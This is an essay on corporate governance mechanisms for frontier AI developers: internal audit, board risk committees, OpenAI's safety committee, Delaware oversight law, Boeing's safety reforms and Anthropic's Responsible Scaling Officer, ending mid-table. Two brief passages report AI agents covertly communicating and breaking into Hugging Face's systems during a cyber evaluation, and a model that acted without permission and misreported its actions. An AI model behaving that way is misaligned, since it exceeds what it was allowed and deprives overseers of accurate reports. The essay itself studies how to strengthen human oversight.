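Continuous auditing could spare the evaluator from having to come forward, an advantage that Gomez and colleagues do not mention. Software could compare every recorded test score with the rating the company gave the model and alert the auditors to a mismatch. This would work only if she had recorded her score against the threshold and nobody had rewritten the threshold since. The paper describes continuous auditing as the least mature option, best suited to system controls and some technical signals, and warns that the automated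 tools need auditing too.

A developer could get further by combining the options. It would need in-house auditors already cleared to read evaluation results, because an outside firm might spend the ten days agreeing terms. It would also need a work plan that the chief audit executive could change as soon as a concern arrived. Gomez and colleagues describe such rolling plans as ambitious and better suited to a well-resourced department. Most importantly, the auditors would have to keep the question narrow. They could interview the evaluator and her lead, read the test logs, and establish what the framework's threshold is, whether the score met it, and who decided to discount the score. The chief audit executive could then tell the audit committee, before the release, that the company had set aside a result on one manager's judgement. The finding would be limited, but directors would know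 about the disagreement while they could still act on it.

This would not stop the release. Under the institute's standards, the chief audit executive is not responsible for resolving the risk, and neither Schuett nor Gomez and colleagues would let auditors hold a model back. Stopping the release would depend on whether the directors met, or at least talked, in the remaining days.

In a list of sample tests, Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors read the minutes of the board and the risk committee to find out whether any release went ahead despite documented safety concerns or dissenting views. This might be the paper's most valuable idea for evaluators, because it would let directors see a pattern in how the company treats dissent, even when each case looked minor. But if a research lead settled a disagreement in conversation, the minutes would not record it, so the developer would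 need to require teams to write down serious disagreements for the test to work.

### Friction, capture and too few experts

Schuett acknowledges that executives and senior researchers may find internal audit bureaucratic and may resist it if they fear what it will uncover. It can also delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its risk assessments, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay would be good for society and might be good for the developer too. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value, or 9%, after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration.

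The Bard example supports only part of that reply. A chatbot that gets a fact wrong in front of investors harms its maker immediately. If an attacker used the evaluator's model against a hospital, most of the damage would fall on other people, and perhaps much later, so the company would have a weaker financial reason to wait. This weaker incentive may be why Schuett does not want to rely on voluntary adoption and thinks regulation will eventually be necessary.

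Management may also capture the auditors. The institute's rules deal with formal power, but Schuett points out that senior executives often find informal ways to influence the department, and he cites research that treats independence as a continuing struggle. *Internal Audit Effectiveness* (Hoos, Lenz and Sarens, 2017) used case studies in Germany to compare more and less effective audit departments, and found that how the audit chief and senior management dealt with each other was a key determinant of how well the department worked. Case studies cannot show how common this is, but the finding suggests that a reporting line to the board may not be enough. Executives may cooperate less with an auditor who quarrels with them, while an auditor who gets on very well with them may become reluctant to embarrass them.

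Research on IT audits raises the same difficulty. Schuett adapts Merhout and Havelka's list of six factors behind good IT audits, one of which is support from senior management. He doubts that AI developers would readily give it, since no law requires them to have an internal audit department and they have historically disliked formal processes. To counter capture, he proposes adding outsiders such as external auditors, independent testers and ethics boards. HBOS had several outside reviewers, but their reports did little to change the bank's course, so this remedy depends on who pays the outsiders and to whom they report.

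Expertise may be the most immediate obstacle. Few people know both AI and internal auditing, which has traditionally focused on finance, and nobody has yet written an audit method for frontier AI. Schuett suggests a mix of training auditors in AI and training AI governance specialists in auditing. In the evaluator's case, the specialist would probably be more useful at first, because an auditor has to understand why a cyber test might be too easy before asking the lead a good question about it. But a specialist hired from the safety team may have worked with the lead for years, which could make them less independent.

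Directors would hear from internal auditors as well as compliance staff, outside testers and others, each with their own view of the company. Combined assurance means coordinating their reports so that they neither duplicate work nor leave gaps. Schuett wants developers and those who check them to use the same terms and risk thresholds, share information about their methods, and submit joint reports where appropriate. Otherwise the board may, for instance, believe that the safety framework is effective without knowing that the company never implemented parts of it. When he wrote, there was little to coordinate, because most outside checks were of models and hardly any looked at how developers governed themselves.

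Joint reports may hide dissent, a risk that Schuett does not discuss. Before several departments can sign one document, they have to agree on its wording, and the easiest way to agree is to leave out what they dispute. According to one of HBOS's risk managers, staff there tried to sort out issues before the committee met, and the directors heard a consensus. A developer that adopts combined assurance could avoid this by listing in the joint report any points on which the contributors still disagree.

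### Does internal audit reduce risk?

Schuett reviews many studies that link internal audit to better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. Most of those outcomes concern the company's own money, so they are weak evidence about whether internal audit reduces harm to others. The most relevant study is *Are internal audits associated with reductions in perceived risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020), which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk and a greater improvement in performance than managers of unaudited units.

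The comparison between units is a strength, since a study of whole companies would struggle to separate the effect of internal audit from other differences between careful and careless firms. But the managers rated their own units. A manager who has just spent weeks answering auditors' questions and fixing the problems they raised has good reason to believe that the effort reduced risk, whether or not it did. Auditors also choose which units to visit, usually because those units look risky, and a unit that starts in a bad state has more room to improve.

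Carcello and colleagues also found larger reductions in perceived risk where the audit department had undergone a quality review, and where the company used it as a training ground for future managers. The training-ground result is surprising, because an auditor who hopes to join management has a reason not to offend it. Perhaps ambitious people make better auditors, or managers listen more readily to someone who may soon be a colleague. But the study measured how managers saw their risks, so it doesn't prove that auditors can safely be close to management. An auditor who never challenged managers might leave them feeling just as safe.

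### WorldCom's auditors go over the finance director's head

The best-known case of internal auditors taking a problem to directors is WorldCom, an American telephone company that made itself look far more profitable than it was by recording some of its running costs as investments. In the spring of 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit, started an audit of capital spending earlier than planned. She did so partly because a colleague had sent her team a newspaper article about a former WorldCom employee who had objected to how the company accounted for such spending and had lost his job.

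Her team found large transfers between accounts with no supporting documents. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, had directed the transfers. Cooper reported to him for administrative purposes, and he asked her to postpone the audit. She went instead to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the board's audit committee. Within about two weeks the committee had heard Sullivan's defence and the board had dismissed him, and on 25 June the company announced that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. In 2003, a special committee of the board reported more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries.

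The route worked for several reasons. Cooper could telephone the committee's chairman herself, and had already taken another accounting dispute to him that year. Her team could search the company's accounting records without asking Sullivan for the evidence. KPMG had recently replaced Arthur Andersen as the external auditor, so it had not approved the earlier accounts and had no reason to defend them. The directors could also ask Sullivan a fairly clear question, namely which accounting rule allowed him to record these costs as investments, and he could not give them a convincing answer.

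The evaluator's research lead could give one. He would tell the directors that laboratory tests of this kind are easier than real attacks, and many experts would agree with him in general. Without a rule to settle the matter, directors may defer to the more senior of the two scientists. WorldCom's auditors also had documents that needed no explanation, whereas an auditor who took up the evaluator's case would be arguing about what a test score means.

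Cooper's success is also less encouraging for ordinary employees than it first appears. Accounting staff had made the false entries on instruction, some with great discomfort, and had not gone to her. The special committee blamed a culture that discouraged dissent and left employees few ways to object that they believed were safe. Internal audit had existed throughout the fraud, but it had concentrated on the efficiency of operations and left the financial statements largely to Arthur Andersen. Cooper could reach the audit committee because, as head of internal audit, she had a director's telephone number and the standing to use it, while the bookkeepers who knew first had no such route or did not believe they had one.

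### Who has to have one

The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, which may be provided by an outside firm other than the company's external auditor. Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta trade, has no such requirement. It proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected. Neither exchange's rules apply to companies with no listed shares, which included OpenAI and Anthropic when Schuett wrote. American law separately requires the audit committees of listed companies to take complaints about accounting, but that requirement would not cover a complaint about a disputed cyber test.

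A stock exchange rule requiring internal audit would do little by itself, because the large technology companies that Schuett looked at in 2022 already had internal auditors, who mostly neglected AI's risks to society. A listed developer could satisfy the New York Stock Exchange's rule with a department that examined invoices and payroll but never reviewed a model evaluation.

When he revised his paper in 2024, Schuett concluded from public information that none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function, though he allowed that a company might have one under another name. The nearest thing he mentions is Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose task is to show how the company's own safety methods could fail. He treats the team as a model for what auditors might do, not as an audit department.

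Outside scrutiny of AI developers had grown by December 2025. Gomez and colleagues describe developers commissioning METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and other organisations to evaluate particular models, and obtaining information security certificates. They found little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers followed their own safety frameworks or governed themselves well, and they name no developer that had set up an internal audit department. Schuett had noted that the first company to do so would probably get most of the good publicity. He also warned, citing research on external audit, that being seen to be audited can matter more to an organisation than what the audit finds.

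## A board committee responsible for AI risk

Cynthia Cooper could take WorldCom's false accounts to Max Bobbitt because he chaired the audit committee, which oversaw the accounts. At many companies, no director has similar responsibility for a disputed test of an AI model's cyber capabilities. A board risk committee, a group of directors that oversees risk, would at least give some directors that responsibility, though an evaluator's concern might still never reach them.

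### What a committee adds to a full board

Companies without a risk committee usually leave risk oversight to the audit committee. The New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees of its listed companies to discuss how management assesses and manages risk. These directors must also oversee the accounts and the external auditor, so they could easily go a year without reading a model evaluation.

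The board sets out a risk committee's mandate in a written charter. At a frontier developer, the charter could require the committee to review every decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework. Members would then have time to study test reports that the full board might see only as one-line summaries. The board can also appoint members who understand AI risk.

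Even expert directors need help from people who do not work for the executives. Otherwise, a director who doubts a cyber evaluation can only question the managers who presented it. American law already lets the audit committees of listed companies hire lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense, and a developer could give its risk committee the same right. The New York Stock Exchange also requires audit committees to meet separately with management and with internal auditors. A risk committee could meet privately with the chief risk officer and the staff who run evaluations, who may answer more freely when the chief executive is absent.

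Governance researchers have argued for such committees at AI developers mostly by reasoning from other industries. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier start from the same problem as Schuett's case for internal audit, which is that part-time directors depend on management for information. They think an independent adviser could reduce risk more easily with direct access to the directors, ideally to a dedicated risk committee. But the directors would also need expertise in risk, a way to use their power (such as a chief risk officer whom they can hold accountable) and the willingness to act. A board that mainly cares about profit or prestige would benefit little from a committee.

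A committee may also lead other directors to stop reading about AI risk because their colleagues are handling it, a drawback that supporters of committees rarely mention. Critics of the three lines model similarly fear that one line will leave a problem to the next.

### Hearing about a release and stopping it

A committee that only receives reports can ask questions and make recommendations to the full board. If it recommends against a release and the chief executive disagrees, the release goes ahead unless the other directors side with the committee. HBOS's Group Risk, which had no veto, was in a similar position.

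Boards can give a committee two stronger powers, the power to halt a release and the right to approve one. If the committee can only halt a release, the model goes out on schedule unless the committee steps in, so it has to learn of a problem in time. An approval right is much more useful to an evaluator who has a concern ten days before release, because executives need the committee's agreement whether or not anyone has complained. They could still present the model as below the threshold without mentioning her concern.

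Either power could cause problems. Non-executive directors who approve each release become partly responsible for decisions they are supposed to judge independently. They may also lack the knowledge to refuse, in which case their approval could make a weak decision look better than it was. For this reason, bank directors mostly set limits and leave individual loans to management. But a bank makes thousands of loans, while a frontier developer releases a handful of major models a year, so its directors could reasonably review each one.

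### When the laboratory is a division

Google DeepMind is part of Google, which Alphabet owns. Alphabet's board can overrule Google's chief executive, and it also oversees search, advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars. In 2024 some investors proposed adding AI oversight to the charter of the board's audit and compliance committee. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed. The result is weak evidence of what other shareholders wanted, because the company's two founders hold a majority of the votes.

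The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework referred the response to a dangerous-capability warning to internal councils, such as its Responsibility and Safety Council. Councils of senior staff can act quickly and probably understand the tests better than directors would. But they are part of management, and an evaluator's warning could pass through all of them without reaching a non-executive director.

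Google could set up a separate board, with its own risk committee, for its AI laboratory, but Google's executives could overrule that board unless it had a binding say over releases. A committee therefore needs to be part of the board that controls release decisions, or to hold a contract that binds the company making them. OpenAI has chosen a contract, after a crisis in which its directors had great formal power but poor information.

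### What OpenAI's directors were told in 2023

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its board controlled the company later formed under it. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

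Helen Toner, one of the three, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey gives an example in her book *The Optimist* (2025). Altman told the board that a joint safety panel of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the documents, she found that the panel had approved only one.

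Hagey also describes how directors found out that Microsoft had tried out GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. After a long board meeting that had not covered the trial, an employee stopped one of them in a hallway and asked whether they knew about it. This may be the closest real case to the evaluator's, and the employee reached the board through a chance encounter.

OpenAI's later directors commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale and announced in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal had resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about the safety of the company's products. The review also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot compare the evidence with Toner's account. Both accounts describe a board that no longer trusted its main source of information, and neither mentions another regular source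 it could have used.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and has since strengthened it considerably. The table shows how its membership and powers have changed.

| Date | Members | Power over a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, joined in June by Paul Nakasone | Recommend measures to the full board |
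| September 2024 | Zico Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman | Delay a release, along with the full board |
| October 2025 | The same four | Approve the company's safety decisions under a contract, and halt a release |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | No announced change |

The committee that OpenAI (2024) first announced included the chief executive, whose proposals it would review. Fortune (2024) reported that he left it that September. Kolter, the new chair, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

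The committee's present powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, attached conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but he may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and must receive whatever safety information its directors get. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

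The most useful term for the evaluator is the committee's power to halt a release even if the model is below the risk thresholds. She and her research lead disagree about whether the model has crossed one. With this power, directors could conclude that the doubt was serious enough to wait, without deciding who is right or accusing the lead of breaking the safety framework.

Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over the restructuring, cites his testimony in a critical review. The group found the testimony encouraging but noted that nobody outside the company knows which models the committee delayed or why.

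The same group points out that the committee's members work part-time and that there is no public evidence of staff dedicated to supporting them. The members may well have help that OpenAI has not announced. But if a committee without staff doubts the data it receives, it can only ask the same people for more.

Its independence is also incomplete. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board "to avoid fragmented governance". D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman therefore oversee the company's safety on one board while sharing responsibility for its commercial success on the other. The overlap does let these directors hear about business plans early. But the company has not published the contract, so nobody outside can tell what counts as a safety and security decision.

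Christiano's appointment in September 2026 addresses part of this. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but according to the OpenAI Foundation he will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. By the count of the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, he is one of two directors out of 11 who sit only on the Foundation's board. If the committee's three earlier members have stayed, two of its five members are in that position.

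Christiano also has knowledge that few directors have. He led research at OpenAI on making AI systems act as their developers intend, left in 2021, and later evaluated frontier models for the American government. He would understand an argument about whether a laboratory test resembles a real attack. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A dissenting evaluator would probably find him easier to persuade than most directors.

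### What reaches the committee

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gives the committee power to delay releases and describes how members learn about them. Company leaders brief the committee on the evaluations of major models, and members have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. That engagement could help the evaluator if she or a sympathetic colleague were one of the representatives. But neither this announcement nor the 2025 memorandum gives an employee the right to put an item before the committee.

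A serious incident in the summer of 2026 began long before any release. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May that AI agents that were supposed to be working separately were communicating through an improvised message board, but the team did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a cyber evaluation but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After a server crash, the company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and within days the agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

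The committee is overseeing the investigation, but the group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. Its mandate covers both the development and release of models, so it could have asked for a halt. However, executives brief the committee on evaluations before major releases, and this was a test of models still inside the company. Staff who saw the early signs would have needed a reason and a way to raise them with directors between briefings.

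OpenAI's managers have also held back a model themselves. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its safety team found that the model sometimes carried on without permission and misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* attributes the explanation to the head of safety systems and does not mention the committee. The case is weak evidence about the committee either way, because managers who make the right decision don't need directors to correct them, and the evaluator would need the committee's help when her managers want to go ahead.

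### Ethics boards outside the company

A developer could instead ask outsiders to judge its decisions. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier define an ethics board as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. They consider how such a board could address AI risk by advising the directors, overseeing releases, supporting risk assessments or reviewing how the company manages risk. The board could sit inside the company or be a separate legal entity working under a contract.

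Directors have legal authority over the company, while an ethics board has only the powers that the company gives it. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, can make binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Other companies have closed or ignored their ethics boards. Google shut down an AI advisory council one week after announcing it, following objections to some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the 11 members of the ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board.

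An ethics board might still be better than a risk committee at receiving the evaluator's concern. Schuett and colleagues suggest that it could be a contact point for whistleblowers, with the same independence and confidentiality as internal audit, and take their cases to the board's risk committee. They call this role "very promising" but warn that it could easily make things worse. Employees would have to know about the ethics board and trust it, and at least one member would need experience with whistleblowers.

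They also suggest that the ethics board could advise a whistleblower on going to a government agency or the press. Few companies would willingly pay for that advice, so companies might appoint members who are unlikely to give it. The ethics board could not stop the release by itself unless its contract gave it that power. In the evaluator's case, it would mainly be useful for taking her concern to directors who could.

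### Risk committees at American banks

Risk committees are most common at banks, partly because American law requires them. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, made the Federal Reserve require risk committees at large listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Congress set the threshold at $10 billion in assets and raised it to $50 billion in 2018. An independent director must chair the committee, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm.

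Companies with at least $100 billion in assets face stricter rules. The committee's only job must be to oversee risk. It must meet at least quarterly, keep full records, report directly to the board, and receive a report from the chief risk officer at least every quarter. These requirements cover much of what a frontier developer would need, but they don't give a trader or a junior risk analyst the right to address the committee.

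The best-known evidence that such arrangements help comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli. They hand-collected data on more than 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies and scored each one on the strength and independence of its risk management. Four of the score's six components concerned the chief risk officer, such as whether the bank had one and how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with banking experience and whether it met more often than was typical.

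Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better operating and share performance during it. They also had lower tail risk, meaning smaller average losses on the worst 5% of trading days for their shares. The researchers also found that from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher returns on assets the next year.

A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so a simple comparison of banks could wrongly attribute the lower risk to the appointment. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by comparing each bank with itself over time. This controls for constant differences between banks, but not for changes such as a new chief executive who wants less risk and strengthens the committee in the same year. Their single score also makes it hard to separate the committee's effect from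 the risk officer's. And they measure risk to shareholders, who are not the people an AI-assisted cyberattack would hurt most.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, shows why the frequency of risk committee meetings is hard to interpret. Its risk committee met more than twice as often in 2022 as in 2021, which would have raised the bank's score, but this was probably because the bank was in trouble. The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that management had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the directors had not held management to account.

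### What Delaware law requires of directors

Directors can also be personally liable for failing to find out about risks. Many American companies, including OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, where the courts have developed a duty of oversight since a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Directors breach this duty if they make no effort to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they have one and knowingly ignore the warnings they receive through it. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. This is so hard to show that judges dismiss most such claims early.

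For many years it seemed that almost any reporting system would satisfy directors' duty of oversight. The Delaware Supreme Court made the duty more demanding in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Blue Bell's managers followed food-safety rules and dealt with inspectors, but the board had no food-safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss the subject, and did not require managers to report on it. The court held that directors must try in good faith to have a board-level system for monitoring risks this central to the company.

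The law does not require a committee, and directors may design the system as they like, but they cannot leave a critical safety risk to management and wait to hear about it. At a frontier developer, the board would plausibly need to discuss dangerous capabilities regularly, require executives to report bad test results as well as good ones, and keep minutes showing that directors discussed them. Directors must also respond to serious warnings.

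How far the duty extends to AI is less certain. Delaware judges apply it most readily when a company has broken the law, and are reluctant to punish directors for taking business risks that turned out badly. A release that breached only a voluntary safety framework might have counted as a business risk, but that is harder to argue now that developers face penalties under California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, for breaking their own published frameworks. The duty may also be weaker at a conglomerate. Food safety was obviously critical to Blue Bell, which made little besides ice cream, whereas Alphabet's directors could point to the company's many other businesses.

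In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that officers have an oversight duty too, and must report serious warning signs in their own area to their superiors or the board. This could apply to a chief scientific officer who knew of the evaluator's result, but the evaluator would have to convince the officer that it was a serious warning. A research lead who honestly believed the model was safe would not be acting in bad faith, and would probably not be an officer.

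### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed the main claim to proceed.

Boeing's board had an audit committee responsible for risk, but according to the complaint it concentrated on financial risk. No committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the board did not discuss it regularly. Boeing's internal safety review board had no link to the directors. Managers chose when to tell directors about safety, and what they passed on was mostly favourable. Employees' formal complaints questioning the safety of the 737 MAX reached management but not the board.

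Boeing's directors held their first call about the first crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. Zurn found that this supported a claim under the second part of the duty, because the crash was a warning that the directors should have acted on. Boeing could not rely on the aviation regulator's approval of the aircraft, since a regulator's work does not replace the board's own oversight. An AI developer might try the same defence if a government institute had tested its model.

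The ruling did not establish whether the shareholders' allegations were true, because a judge has to assume at that stage that they are. The parties settled before trial for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or safety, and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees who do certification work on the regulator's behalf.

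Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, first chaired by Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral. The company also set up a safety department whose head reported to both the committee and the chief engineer. Among other tasks, the department investigated employees' complaints of undue pressure and their anonymous safety concerns. The department head's reporting line to the committee is arguably more important than the committee itself, because it gives someone who hears from employees regular access to directors.

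In January 2024 a fuselage panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts needed to hold it in place. Board committees do not inspect individual aircraft, and one accident does not prove that Boeing's board safety committee achieved nothing. But the next month, a review panel convened by the American aviation regulator at the direction of Congress reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other staff on safety culture. About four and a half years after Boeing created the committee, directors who relied on senior managers' accounts would still have had a different picture of the company from the people building the aircraft.

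### Who can put an item on the agenda

The chair of a committee usually settles its agenda with the company's lawyers or corporate secretary, based on what executives propose. The evaluator's dispute would reach the agenda only if someone outside her chain of management could put it there. The chief risk officer could, depending on who can dismiss that officer, and so could the head of internal audit. Outside assessors may become another route. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations that will examine the company's safety work from inside, under protocols that cover discussions with employees and how disputes are resolved. Any of these people could still decide that the evaluator's concern doesn't deserve the directors' time.

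A committee could depend less on managers by asking for dissent. Before each release, it could require the research lead to list every member of the evaluation team who disagreed with the rating, with their reasons in their own words. It could then hear from one of them without managers present. This would take the directors perhaps an hour per model. Dissenting evaluators also wouldn't have to accuse anyone, because everyone on the team would have to answer the same question.

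Directors who read a written warning, question both sides and decide in good faith to release the model are in a much safer legal position than directors who arranged never to see it. Cautious company lawyers may still prefer that disagreements stay in conversation, because under Delaware law a written warning that directors ignore can be used against them in court. But judges have looked for evidence in minutes, and a record of a real discussion would help the directors more than it hurt them.

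The form would fail if the lead left an employee off it, or if she was afraid to answer honestly. In either case, she would need the right to write directly to the committee's chair. To limit the number of letters, the company could give this right only to people who had worked on the evaluation and already raised the matter with their lead. The chair would have, say, two days to decide whether to call a meeting, and the company would hold the release until he answered. He could reject a weak complaint the same afternoon, so an employee who wanted to obstruct a release could not delay it for long.

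Suppose the evaluator writes to the chair on the second day and he convenes the committee on the fourth. The evaluator's lead explains why the test was easier than a real attack, and the evaluator explains why she thinks the difference is too small to matter. The members then need their own adviser who can read the logs and has a few days to do it. If the adviser cannot settle the question before the tenth day, a committee with an approval right can withhold approval until it is settled. A committee that can only make recommendations would have to persuade the chief executive to delay a scheduled launch.

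## An independent Responsible Scaling Officer

A board committee that meets every few weeks or months needs someone inside the company who can take up a concern on the day an evaluator raises it. Since 2023, Anthropic has had a post that could serve this purpose. Its Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. An officer who did not answer to the people building and selling the models could, in principle, take the concern to directors without asking the evaluator's managers. At Anthropic, however, the officer also helps decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

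### What Anthropic's officer does

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, the officer has to:

- propose updates to the policy when it needs them;
- approve decisions to develop or deploy models, using the company's risk assessments;
- review major contracts for consistency with the policy;
- oversee how the company implements the policy and whether it commits enough resources;
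- receive and address reports that the company may not be complying;
- make judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The officer therefore both interprets the policy and hears complaints that the company has misapplied it. If the officer has already agreed with the research lead that the model is below the threshold, the evaluator has to bring her complaint to someone who has decided against her.

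Directors learn of the officer's decisions mainly through Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risks. The company's specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy. They send their decision, the report and the criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must approve a report beforehand only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

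Because the criticisms go to the board along with the report, an evaluator who put her dissent in writing could expect directors to receive it, but only after the decision and among comments from many other people. Anthropic also releases models between Risk Reports. If one is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the company must publish a separate analysis of its risks, but the policy doesn't require anyone to send colleagues' criticisms of that analysis to the board.

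Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously or by name, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, documenting what it finds and protecting the person from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. If the officer rejected the evaluator's report ten days before a release, the directors would probably learn of the rejection after the release.

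The 2023 version of the policy required the officer to tell the board and the trust every quarter how far the company had implemented it, including any deficiencies. The quarterly update in the current policy covers only what staff have reported, so the directors depend more on employees coming forward. However, an outside reviewer also checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures.

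The evaluator might not be able to use this process at Anthropic, because the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its references to cyber operations when it rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave no explanation. The process would therefore apply to her case only if her employer had copied Anthropic's officer role and kept a cyber threshold of its own. Even then, a research lead who misjudges a test in good faith has not obviously broken any rule, and the officer could set the evaluator's report aside as a scientific disagreement.

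### Who has asked for an independent officer

Researchers have criticised Anthropic's framework at length, but none appears to have published a full proposal for an independent Responsible Scaling Officer. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), an early critique from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares the framework's first version with British government guidance. It recommends more precise risk thresholds, a commitment to alert governments when a model crosses one, and outside verification of test results at a lower level of danger than Anthropic had planned, but does not discuss the officer.

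Their complaint about thresholds still helps to explain why the officer's independence matters. One of Anthropic's thresholds at the time was a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anderson-Samways and colleagues pointed out that experts could easily disagree about what that meant. Whoever interprets a vague threshold has a great deal of power. The researchers suggested borrowing numbers from other industries, where the highest tolerable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people or more ranges from one in 10,000 a year to one in 10 billion. A number would give the officer less room for interpretation, but it would not settle the evaluator's dispute, because neither she nor her lead could say how a score on a cyber test translates into a yearly chance of disaster.

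Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), mention the officer only in passing in their review of the 2026 rewrite. They criticize Anthropic for setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to redact, and they suggest that the board should sign off on models above a certain level of capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi counts the policy's veto points among the few commitments that seem to matter. He says the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust hold these vetoes. But he thinks the whole arrangement depends on trusting the company, since it can change the policy at any time. Reviewers who score developers' frameworks look for an executive risk officer, a post closer to a bank's chief risk officer than Anthropic's officer is.

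*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), whose lead author worked at GovAI, makes the most direct criticism of relying on one safety employee. The paper says such a person may have reasons to play down difficult findings, or too little authority to make the company act on them. It proposes escalation to the board as a further step, but no changes to how the company appoints or pays the officer.

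### The parts of independence

Guidance from bank supervisors already covers most of what independence would involve. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) recommends that a chief risk officer have no responsibility for any revenue-earning business line and hold no other senior management post. The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment, dismissal and pay. The officer should have direct access to directors, who should be able to meet the officer without management present. If the bank removes the officer, it should generally disclose this publicly and should discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

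These recommendations give an AI developer four parts of a definition. Because the officer handles staff reports, the definition also needs a fifth part naming someone else to receive complaints about the officer.

| Part of independence | Anthropic's officer |
| --- | --- |
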